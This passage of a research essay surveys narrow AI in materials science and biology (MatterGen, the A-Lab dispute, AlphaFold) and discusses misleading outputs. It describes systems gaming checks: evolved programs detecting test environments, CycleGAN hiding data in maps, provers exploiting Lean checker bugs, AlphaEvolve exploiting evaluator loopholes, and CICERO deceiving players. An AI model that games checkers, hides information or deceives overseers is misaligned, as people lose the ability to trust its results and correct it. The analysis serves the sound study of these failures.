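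The training data were about 608,000 crystals with up to 20 atoms in the repeating block. Zeni and colleagues define a crystal as "stable" if it is less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. In DFT checks on 1,024 generated crystals, 75% met this definition, but only 3% were below the hull. The A₃B at −0.20 would also count as stable by this definition.

The team then added small adjustable components to the network and trained them on crystals with known properties. The training set for bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides, had only 5,000 labelled examples, two of which exceeded 400 gigapascals (GPa). With 180 property calculations, MatterGen found 106 new candidates above that level, while a search through existing crystals found 40. A later method, MatInvent, trains such generators by reinforcement learning. *Accelerating inverse materials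 design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that MatInvent usually reaches a target after about 1,000 property calculations, whereas earlier methods typically needed more than 10,000 labelled examples.

For a laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values of the bulk modulus. Automatic filters reduced these to 75, experts chose four, and the laboratory managed to make one, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, which had a target of 200 GPa. The team estimated the sample's bulk modulus from four stiffness measurements and reported the highest result, 169 GPa, because the powder was probably not fully compact. That result is within 20% of the target, but the average of the four, 158 GPa, is 21% below it.

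The product also differed from the prediction. MatterGen had given tantalum and chromium separate positions in the crystal, but in the sample they shared positions at random. This is called compositional disorder and is very common. DFT cannot represent a position that is one-third tantalum, so computed databases contain only ordered structures. A known disordered material can therefore reappear as several ordered ones that seem new.

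*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that this happened to MatterGen. In 1971, chemists reported a disordered oxide with equal parts tantalum and chromium. That oxide was in the reference data the team used to check for novelty, and the training data included ordered versions of it. Nobody had reported the exact proportions of TaCr₂O₆, but Juelsholt regards it as one more point in a known series whose proportions can vary continuously. The original analysis also treated the atoms as motionless, which distorts the estimated composition. After correcting this, Juelsholt found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the 50% of the known compound than to the 33% of the predicted one. The known compound, at 181 GPa, is also stiffer than the predicted one.

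Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again because some details of the original instrument are unknown. But even if the composition was right, the experiment is better evidence that MatterGen can target a chosen property than that it can invent a new material.

### A robot that follows the literature

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tries to make predicted compounds with little human help. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. The researchers took the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. All 57 were on or very near the hull, should survive in air, and needed only readily available ingredients.

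For each target, the A-Lab first tries up to five recipes based on the scientific literature. Its recipe model draws on 33,343 procedures that software extracted from 24,304 publications. It identifies known materials similar to the target and selects ingredients based on theirs, much as a chemist would. Another model suggests a heating temperature. Robots then weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and place it in an X-ray diffractometer. The instrument records a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and neural networks use the pattern to estimate which crystals are present.

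If the target makes up less than half of the product, the A-Lab plans a new recipe. It records which pairs of substances have reacted and what they formed, and combines this with computed energies to avoid routes that are unlikely to produce the target. For example, its first route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ passed through two intermediate substances that could release only 0.008 eV per atom by forming the target. The A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate that could release 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

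Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds. Planning from the A-Lab's own results improved the yield of nine targets, six of which the first recipes had failed to produce. Even so, only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. A target's distance from the hull did not clearly predict success. Slow reactions were the most common problem among the 17 failures. Two of the failed targets formed when people reground the powders by hand and heated them further.

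### Were the A-Lab's compounds new?

When first published, the article was titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and reported 41 compounds from 58 targets. Chemists at Princeton and University College London soon disputed it. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

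They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had then classed as full successes:

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A disordered version was already known, and nothing shows that the product is ordered | 24 |
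| The compound itself was already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the compounds that people finished by hand, illustrates the problem of disorder. The predicted structure gives magnesium and nickel separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the crystal's repeating block shrinks steadily as nickel is added, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. Five other products were probably known relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

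In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Referees reviewed the new analysis. They also removed "novel" from the article's title and stated in the text that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

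The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. The A-Lab team is in a stronger position on whether the lab made the materials it was aiming for, because they had the original measurements, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and did not consider their own fits definitive. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what counts as success. The A-Lab often succeeded if a disordered product counts, but it often has not been shown to have succeeded if only the predicted ordered crystal does. X-rays alone sometimes cannot show whether a product is ordered, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them almost identically.

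A program could have done some of the novelty checking. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes one that compares the geometry of crystals. The A-Lab team had originally reported 43 compounds, counting partial successes and the two that people finished by hand. Within seconds, the program found close matches for all 43 in a database of known structures. Only two of the matches had the same composition, so chemists would still have to decide whether the other compounds were different enough to count as new.

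### Stable, new, made and useful

A crystal predicted to be stable may already be known, may be one that nobody can make, or may have no use. By 2026 the field had made much more progress in predicting stability than in showing that a crystal was new, making it, or finding a use for it.

Large databases each list around 100,000 compounds that are stable by calculation, but they often disagree about which compounds are stable. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these databases on 34 three-element compounds. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull (stable) in one and above it (unstable) in another.

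The team then tried to make all 34 by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Eight formed ordered crystals. Six of these had a structure that at least one database listed as the most stable, and two had a related structure slightly above the hull. Ten formed a disordered structure related to the predicted one, although for three of these the X-ray data could not rule out the ordered form. Another formed a different random mixture, eleven separated into several substances, and four gave results the team could not interpret.

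Of the eight that formed, three were already in the literature, although the team had tried to exclude known compounds. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new. The remaining two are borderline. One has a composition that chemists had listed in 1974 without giving its structure, and the other has a known structure type at a new composition.

Other groups have had very different results when they tried to make predicted compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues review several of these attempts, including work by teams led by Gautier, Narayan and Prein.

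| Test | Compounds tried | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's team, a single chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan's team, sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein's team, targets from databases | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| A-Lab, corrected count | 57 | 36, counting disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| MatterGen | 4 | 1, disordered | None, according to Juelsholt |
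| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The best result came from chemists who worked in a family of compounds they understood well, calculated each hull themselves and chose targets far below it. Their six purest products were at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in the 2026 test. This suggests that the databases' long lists include many candidates too close to the hull for DFT calculations to establish whether they are stable.

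Better filters may help. Di Gianluca and colleagues used an existing neural network that estimates, from the formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. The 14 targets with a predicted chance above 50% all failed to form. Eleven targets had a chance below 20%, lay below the hull in one particular database, and passed a test of whether the crystal would remain stable as its atoms vibrate. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. However, the team identified these criteria after seeing the results, so the success rate will probably be lower on new compounds. Each filter is a narrow calculation that requires no knowledge of people.

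There is less evidence that the crystals are useful. GNoME's database yielded 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries, but they were judged promising from calculated properties. MatterGen's magnets and hard materials would need other properties that the team did not target. Automated laboratories have done better when they improve a familiar type of material and measure the property directly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a robot laboratory called Rainbow that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals and tuned their brightness and colour purity at six target colours. Another laboratory found brighter lead-free nanomaterials in 12 hours, according to StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026).

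These laboratories start from materials that people already wanted to improve, so we can learn little from their success about the hundreds of thousands of untested predictions. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) still describes connecting crystal generators to automated laboratories at scale as an open challenge. Even a material with the right property needs a good deal of human work before anyone benefits from it.

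### Where human text comes in

GNoME and MatterGen learn from crystals and calculated energies, so the answers to the four questions are similar for them and for a protein predictor. The A-Lab differs because it acts in the physical world and learns from published recipes.

| | GNoME | MatterGen | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text in its training | None | None | Recipes extracted from about 24,000 publications |
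| Does it represent other agents? | Nothing in its data or objective calls for it | The same | The same, though its recipes reflect chemists' habits |
| Does it represent itself and its training? | Only through the spread of its energy estimates | No sign of it | Only through its confidence in identifying crystals and its record of past reactions |
| Does it pursue goals over many steps? | In a limited sense: researchers run rounds of search and retraining | No, it refines one crystal towards a requested property | Yes, it keeps changing the recipe until the target forms or its options run out |
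| Does it act in an open environment? | No | No | Partly: it handles real powders and furnaces, but only through a fixed set of operations |

The A-Lab's use of text shows that a system can learn from human writing without learning much about the writers. Its recipe models used ingredients, temperatures and procedures that software had extracted from publications. The main trace of the chemists in these data is their preference for certain ingredients. A model can reproduce this preference by picking the most common ingredients, without representing what any chemist believed or wanted. Similarly, AlphaFold reproduces the habits of the laboratories that supplied its structures.

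It is unclear how much the A-Lab needed this knowledge. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 successes, but the A-Lab always tried those first and planned its own only when they fell short. For the other six targets, the literature-based recipes yielded nothing, and the A-Lab succeeded by using recorded reactions and computed energies, so this approach can sometimes work where the literature fails. Nobody has reported how many of the 36 the A-Lab would have made with no recipes to start from.

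Newer projects use much less filtered text. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a successor to the A-Lab that makes air-sensitive lithium compounds and uses language-model agents to reason about them. Di Gianluca and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to write analysis code, run fits of X-ray patterns and search the literature, but made the final decisions themselves. Although these projects still study crystals, their language models learned from text that often describes people, so a project's subject matter alone no longer shows whether its AI can model minds.

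## Misleading results from systems that model no minds

AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts ordered shapes for parts of a protein that are actually disordered, and a biologist may believe them. A system can therefore give someone a false belief without modelling minds. This is an ordinary error, which the training objective penalises and better training makes rarer. Misleading output is more worrying when training or search rewards it, because more optimisation then makes the problem worse.

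### Functional and strategic deception

A harmless hoverfly has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp. Birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave it alone, so striped flies have more offspring, even though the fly has no idea what the bird believes. This is functional deception, in which a selection process such as evolution, training or search favours outputs because they produce false beliefs. It works the same way in machines. In strategic deception, the deceiver represents the victim's belief and uses it in a plan, as Anne does if she wants Sally to keep looking in the basket.

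*AI Deception* offers three tests for telling functional deception from error, none of which requires looking inside the system. The first is whether the output becomes more likely the more it benefits the system. The second is whether it recurs in similar situations and gets stronger over time. The third is whether the receiver's beliefs and actions, and the system's payoff, change when an experimenter changes the output.

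The survey also counts automatic evaluators as possible receivers, so it classifies some specification gaming as deception. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designers wanted. Calling this deception stretches the word, because a program that adds up points has no beliefs. A better question is whether the score misled the people who relied on it.

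### Three older cases

The best-known examples are old and come from systems that are tiny by current standards. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected many of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. He wanted to block mutations that made them copy faster, so he ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The population still sped up, because the test environment supplied different inputs from the main one, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs.

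Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. This worked until programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only for some of the random inputs. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, its descendants kept the advantage. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any program that was about to outpace its ancestors.

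The robot hand example comes from early work on learning from human preferences by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. People watched short clips of a simulated hand and chose those where it seemed closer to grasping an object. A network learned to predict their choices, and the hand trained on its predictions. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

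The third case is an image translator called CycleGAN, which Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler examined in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). One network, *G*, turns an aerial photograph *x* into a street map, and another, *F*, turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards maps that a third network classifies as real. It also penalises ‖*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*‖, the difference between the recovered photograph and the original. Street maps leave out details such as skylights, yet the recovered photographs showed them in the right places. *G* had stored the missing details in the map as colour variations too faint for people to notice. This satisfied both parts of the objective, but a person looking at the map would have concluded that the details were gone.

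The copying programs and the image translator had no model of a person. The robot hand is a less clear example, because the network that predicted people's choices is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, though it didn't need to model minds.

### False proofs that passed

Search has also found flaws in the checkers used in automated mathematics. Lean's kernel is meant to reject every invalid proof, but provers often communicate with Lean through an interface that can have bugs.

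In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe a billion-parameter prover they trained from scratch using a search much like AlphaProof's. Their interface originally did not have the kernel check what each step added to the proof, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs that the search found. One was for the theorem that if σ(*x*) = 5*x* − 12 and σ(*x* + 1) = σ⁻¹(*x*), then *x* = 47/24. The theorem is true, since 5*x* − 7 = (*x* + 12)/5 gives 24*x* = 47, but the accepted proof omits the algebra and leaves a gap, and Lean rejects it when run on the whole proof.

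The prover could exploit a bug in the interface without modelling how the interface worked. Its search tries many steps and keeps those that the interface accepts, so it counts a step that exploits a bug as progress.

A similar problem affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Lean has a command that searches its library for a useful result and leaves a marked gap in the proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that a bug could suppress the usual warning about the gap, and that at least three of DeepSeek's published proofs relied on this bug. Users of the Lean Zulip forum (2025) pointed out that another command, which lists everything a proof assumes, would have revealed the gaps.

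Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran that command on every proof accepted in their experiments. They tested the smaller version of DeepSeek's prover on 659 undergraduate competition problems, both by generating whole proofs and by tree search.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with an accepted proof | Removed by the audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
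| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With whole proofs, making four times as many attempts added five apparent solutions but only one that survived the audit. These are single runs, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference between the two methods to the search procedure. Two other provers produced no proofs of this kind. DeepSeek's prover tried the trick on only one of 200 physics problems, and it failed. Vamshi and Yang suspect that the prover didn't know the formal physics well enough to set up the trick. Its skill at getting past checkers seems to be limited to familiar material.

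### How much these provers learned from people

The ideal evidence would come from a prover trained only on formal data. AlphaGeometry is the nearest example. Duan and colleagues found a faulty step in one of its proofs, but nothing suggests that its training favoured that step.

Designers of formal provers anticipated the risk early. *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepHOL, a prover trained on formal proofs. DeepHOL writes its output for a separate checker, which passes every proof through a trusted core of about 400 lines of code, so nobody has to trust the search or the interface.

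NanoProof comes close to the ideal, but its network was trained first on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, and then on about 258,000 steps from formal proofs. DeepSeek's prover is further from it. According to InfoQ (2025), the smaller version was built on an earlier DeepSeek prover and the larger one on a general-purpose model. Lean users reported that the trick was common in the smaller version, which suggests that the larger model's broader knowledge wasn't needed to find it.

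Systems driven by a general-purpose model are weaker evidence here, because their models may already represent what people believe. AlphaEvolve, for example, has a language model rewrite programs and keeps those that an evaluator scores highly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators checked only selected points when testing whether a function was positive, and others used unreliable answers from cheap language models.

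In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini agents write unfinished proofs and other Gemini agents rate them, partly for plausibility. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) examines highly rated attempts at problems the system failed to solve. Many put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the instructions forbade this. Others relied on nonexistent lemmas that the agent described as established results. Selecting for plausibility may have encouraged such drafts, but the drafts alone don't show whether the agent had any idea what its raters would believe. None counted as a solution, because the final check accepts only complete proofs.

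### How these failures differ from scheming

A scheming AI would hide its aims from a particular overseer, prepare for tests it had not yet faced and plan how to avoid discovery. The failures of narrow systems generally look different, and a better checker should generally remove them, but both claims need some qualification.

Ofria's programs got around a changed test, but only after generations of exposure to it had produced suitable variants in the population. No single program noticed the change and altered its plans. DeepSeek's prover likewise had no way around Vamshi and Yang's audit, which had played no part in its training. A new test is therefore especially valuable against a narrow system that has finished training. A scheming system might have read about the audit and prepared for it.

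This advantage disappears if developers train the system to pass the new test. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks in a prover's training, because they expect provers to "find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". That is sensible if the checks are complete, but if they have a gap, training will push the prover towards it, and developers will need another test to detect this.

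CycleGAN complicates the claim about concealment because its network hid information from people without planning to. One part of its objective rewarded keeping the details, and another rewarded maps that looked ordinary. Hidden information in a system's output is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the system planned to deceive anyone. People also can't assume that a narrow system's failures will be visible.

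Better checkers remove many of these failures, but stricter ones can also reject valid proofs. Kripner and Straka have the kernel check what each new step adds, and they also verify every finished proof directly in Lean. The interface's maintainers had tried checking the entire proof after every step, but this rejected some valid proofs that split into branches.

Even a mature proof checker can contain flaws. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed that a bug let a short, bogus proof of the theorem pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The next version fixed the bug. People at the security company found it, but an AI prover could presumably have found it too.

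The kernel also cannot detect a faulty translation of the problem into formal language. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five standard benchmarks and found 398 flaws that a machine could confirm, such as false statements and contradictory assumptions. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which can silently change a theorem's meaning. A Lean Zulip user reported that DeepSeek's prover had apparently solved one benchmark problem by exploiting an error in its formal statement.

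A misleading result can be useful if people examine it. The word "density" was ambiguous in two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Tsoukalas and colleagues' system proved unintended versions of both. After the team corrected the statements, the system solved those as well. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, runs AI systems on its statements from time to time to expose such mistakes.

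### Where stronger optimisation could change this

The more attempts a search makes, the more likely it is to exploit a rare flaw. If each attempt has probability ε of exploiting a flaw, the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts does so is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this probability is about 3% for 32 attempts, 12% for 128 and 95% for 3,000.

An accepted proof is more likely to be false when the problem is hard. Suppose that on each attempt a prover has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a real proof and a one in 1,000 chance of finding a false one that passes the checker. The first accepted proof will then be false about 91% of the time. On an easy problem, with a 10% chance of a real proof and the same chance of a false one, it would be false only about 1% of the time. A checker that seems reliable on school problems might therefore do badly on research problems,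 even if neither the checker nor the prover's understanding of it has changed.

Fixing an evaluator's flaws one at a time may leave similar flaws in place. Suppose an evaluator requires a function to be at least zero everywhere between 0 and 1, but tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10π*x*) passes because it is zero at every tested point, but it is negative everywhere in between. Halving the spacing catches this function but not −sin²(20π*x*). A better evaluator would also establish a limit *L* on how steep the function can be. If the tested points are a distance *h* apart and every tested value is at least *Lh*/2, the function can't fall below zero between them, which rules out all loopholes of this kind.

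Mathematics often permits such guarantees, but experimental science seldom does. A crystal generator, for example, can keep proposing ordered versions of known disordered compounds until someone makes them. Laboratory tests are a better check, but they are far too slow to run on every candidate.

Developers can also limit what the search can access. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, keep the evaluator separate from the agents whose work it scores, so the agents can't read its code or write their own scores. This blocks direct tampering, but repeated scoring still reveals something about what the evaluator accepts.

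The most serious possibility is that selection eventually produces a model of the checker. Predicting what a checker will accept helps a system score well, and AlphaGeometry2 already receives lists of what its deduction engine can and can't prove. If the checker is a program, the model would represent only a program. If the checker is a person, or a network trained to predict a person's approval, selection would favour learning what people find convincing, and functional deception could gradually become strategic. None of the narrow systems described here shows this happening, but the possibility is a reason to keep human approval out of their training where a physical or formal test will do, in line with Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits.

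### CICERO and the choice of domain

Some narrow systems do model other players, because their task requires it. Meta built CICERO to play the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no agreement is binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report that CICERO played 40 online games against people and earned more than twice the average score.

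CICERO predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversation. Its planner assumes that each player *i* wants to do well but also plays much as people usually do, and so roughly maximises

*uᵢ*(π) − λ · *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here *uᵢ*(π) is the player's expected result when everyone follows the strategies π, *D* measures how far the player's strategy πᵢ departs from typical human play τᵢ, and λ sets how much that departure matters. CICERO chooses its moves this way, and a language model writes messages to match the plan. CICERO has a model of minds, because it estimates how each message would change the other players' moves before sending it. It discards messages that would hurt its own prospects.

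Meta's team tried to make CICERO honest by training it to write messages that fit its intended moves. But a message that is true when CICERO sends it can become false if the planner later chooses different moves. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) argue that some cases went beyond this. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone attacked there, and told Germany that England believed the promise. A change of plan doesn't explain that sequence well. Still, the transcript doesn't show whether CICERO represented England's false belief as a step in its plan or merely produced messages that suited each listener.

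CICERO's language model had learned from general human text before it learned Diplomacy, so one might blame the text. Poker shows that the objective alone can be enough. Suppose the pot holds *P*, a player bets *B*, and a share *b* of such bets are bluffs, while the rest come from hands that always win. An opponent who calls gains *b*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *b*)*B* on average. This is zero when

*b* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*),

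so a player who bets the size of the pot should be bluffing one time in three. If the player never bluffed, opponents would simply fold. A program can learn this by playing against copies of itself, without reading a word about people. *AI Deception* lists poker programs that bluff successfully, and also AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which misled opponents about where it would attack.

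Poker programs, AlphaStar and CICERO are about as narrow as AlphaFold, since each was built for a single kind of task. But their opponents act on their beliefs, and the programs score better when those beliefs are wrong. A protein folds the same way whatever anyone believes about it. A developer who wants a system with little use for a model of minds therefore has to consider what the task rewards as well as how narrow it is.

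## The research work that people do around narrow systems

AlphaFold has little need to model minds, partly because people do the parts of a research project that involve other people. In one discovery that used AlphaFold, people still had a lot of this work to do.

### How a lab found what joins sperm to egg

The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how sperm and egg cells fuse. *Same gene, opposite sexes* describes how Pauli's team removed the gene for a protein called Bouncer from zebrafish in 2018, after which normal sperm could no longer fertilise the fish's eggs. When the team swapped the Bouncer genes of zebrafish and medaka, a distantly related fish, the two species could produce hybrids. Bouncer evidently helps determine which sperm can fertilise an egg.

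The team did not know what Bouncer bound to on the sperm. Experiments had shown that fertilisation requires several sperm proteins, including Spaca6 (*The Sperm Protein Spaca6 is Essential for Fertilization in Zebrafish*). But researchers did not yet know what most of these proteins bind to, according to *Divergent molecular signatures in fish Bouncer proteins define cross-fertilization boundaries*.

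AlphaFold then predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026), this led Pauli's team to propose that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, form a complex that recognises Bouncer. The team tested the idea in further experiments and published the result in the journal *Cell* in 2024.

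The table divides this project into eight steps. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Step | Who did it | Does it call for a model of minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Pauli's lab | Partly: it helps to know what colleagues would value and what rivals are doing |
| Gathering data | The lab, other fertilisation researchers, and the experimenters who filled the protein archives | Very little |
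| Defining the objective | The lab for this project, DeepMind and the organisers of CASP for structure prediction | Very little here, more when the goal is human welfare |
| Running the system | AlphaFold makes the prediction | No |
| Selecting candidates | The lab, using AlphaFold's predictions | No, but it is open-ended |
| Experimenting | The lab | No, but it takes manual skill and improvisation |
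| Interpreting | The lab | Very little, but it is open-ended |
| Convincing others | The lab, before editors, referees and database curators | Yes |

Interpreting an experiment is hard because nobody can list the possible explanations in advance. If gene-edited fish are fertile when the hypothesis predicted they would be infertile, the hypothesis may be wrong, another protein may have taken over, or the edit may have failed. Because none of these explanations involves anyone's beliefs, a system could in principle work through them without modelling people, although it would need much broader knowledge than AlphaFold has.

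People also choose the candidates that a narrow system examines. *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse* describes how another team looked for the equivalent complex in mammals, using AlphaFold to search systematically for pairs of proteins that might bind. The search itself was unguided, but the researchers had chosen which proteins to include, mostly ones already known to matter for fertilisation. The search produced a predicted complex of three sperm proteins and two egg proteins, which still needs to be tested.

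Convincing others depends much more on understanding people. An author has to anticipate a referee's objections and work out which control experiments would answer them. Curators of a protein database then decide whether the article's evidence is strong and new enough to include. They linked the *Cell* article to eight proteins.

Some of this need to model minds arises because people do the work, not because the science requires it. The head of a lab has to notice when a student has misunderstood a protocol, but this task doesn't arise in a robot lab, which has no students. People also need less persuading to accept a proof checked by Lean's kernel than to accept the result of an experiment on fish.

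### Turning a human need into a task

AlphaFold takes a string of amino acids as input, so someone has to work out which strings would help a patient. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call this the specification problem. A system that models people can draw directly on their preferences to find out what would be useful. For a system that doesn't, people have to turn each useful task into one that can be defined precisely without referring to people. They could delegate this work to another system, but that system couldn't model people either.

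In Hill and Stein's account of an early HIV drug, researchers started with the need to keep people with AIDS alive. They narrowed this to stopping the virus from replicating, and then to blocking one of its enzymes, because viruses with a disabled copy of that enzyme were not infectious. In 1989 structural biologists reported the enzyme's shape. Chemists could then look for a molecule that fits its binding site, a task that a narrow system could help with.

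A molecule that fits its target enzyme may still damage DNA, or the liver may break it down before it can work. Animal studies and clinical trials exist largely to catch such problems. In trials, patients' expectations can also affect how they feel, so researchers often hide who is getting the drug. To do this well, they have to think about what patients and doctors might guess.

Kumar and Garrabrant warn that explicit objectives usually omit things people care about. One remedy is to let the machine work out what its users meant, but in 2019 the two researchers found it hard to see how a machine could do this without modelling people.

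Structure prediction avoids much of this problem because the field had already specified the task. CASP scored predictions by the share of amino acids placed close enough to their experimental positions, and its assessors treated a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experimental result. Experimenters had also spent five decades building the archive that AlphaFold learned from. Hill and Stein estimate that it held about 130,000 unique structures, which would have cost $13 billion at their rough figure of $100,000 each. A field without such a score and archive has to build both before it can train a similar system.

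Once people have specified a task this well, others can reuse it with almost no effort. Pauli's lab needed only a sequence. The remaining problem is to specify what to do with the answer. Kumar and Garrabrant ask what would follow if a system mastered theorem proving or could build objects atom by atom. Giving people access to such a system would not obviously produce the future they want.

### What biologists did after AlphaFold

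DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 and its first 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021. Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures that biologists deposited in the Protein Data Bank from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates, and found no decline, even though the predictions might have reduced the need for slow, expensive experiments. Over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects.

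Biologists who determine protein shapes by experiment changed how they worked once AlphaFold could predict those shapes. Most of them fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the scattered rays to the protein's shape. This is easier if they can start from a similar shape, which used to require a related protein whose shape was already known. When no such relative existed, biologists who started from a known or predicted shape were using an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time by the end of the period, compared with about 10% of the time when a relative did exist.

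One reason to keep doing experiments is that they can show a protein's shape with a particular drug attached, whereas predictions usually show the protein in its default state. Hill and Stein add that biologists may prefer to continue the work they trained for, even when it contributes little.

One study measured AlphaFold's effect on other research using a database of 546,646 proteins, about 8% of which were already solved, meaning they had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little information about these, but a lot about the rest. After its release, the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on solved ones, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. For example, if papers on solved proteins had grown by 10%, a relative rise of 22% would mean that papers on unsolved ones had grown by 34%.

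This comparison assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold. They grew at the same rate before the release, and papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the assumption. But solved proteins had previously attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the unsolved ones started from a low base.

Hill and Stein found no similar rise in tests of whether small molecules bind to the unsolved proteins, an early step in drug discovery. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies often keep such tests private.

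In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) evaluated AlphaFold for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. They studied about 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures, and traced AlphaFold's influence through citations. They compared scientists who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists with similar earlier careers, and also estimated the effects of other leading advances. Google DeepMind supported the study but did not control its methods or conclusions.

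Scientists who built on AlphaFold deposited 45 to 49% more experimental structures than the comparison group. The evidence on applied research was less consistent:

| Outcome | Papers that build on AlphaFold | Their researchers | Their laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on disease | No more likely | 9.3% more likely | 5.0% more likely |
| Citations from clinical articles | Almost twice as likely | No clear change | No clear change |
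| Citations from patents | More likely | More likely | More likely |

Patent citations increased by between 22.6 and 34.2% for papers and researchers, similar to the increase for other leading advances. The study can't fully separate AlphaFold's effect from the kind of scientist who adopts it, since better-funded or more ambitious scientists might have done more of this work anyway. Citations also probably overstate how much scientists use the tool.

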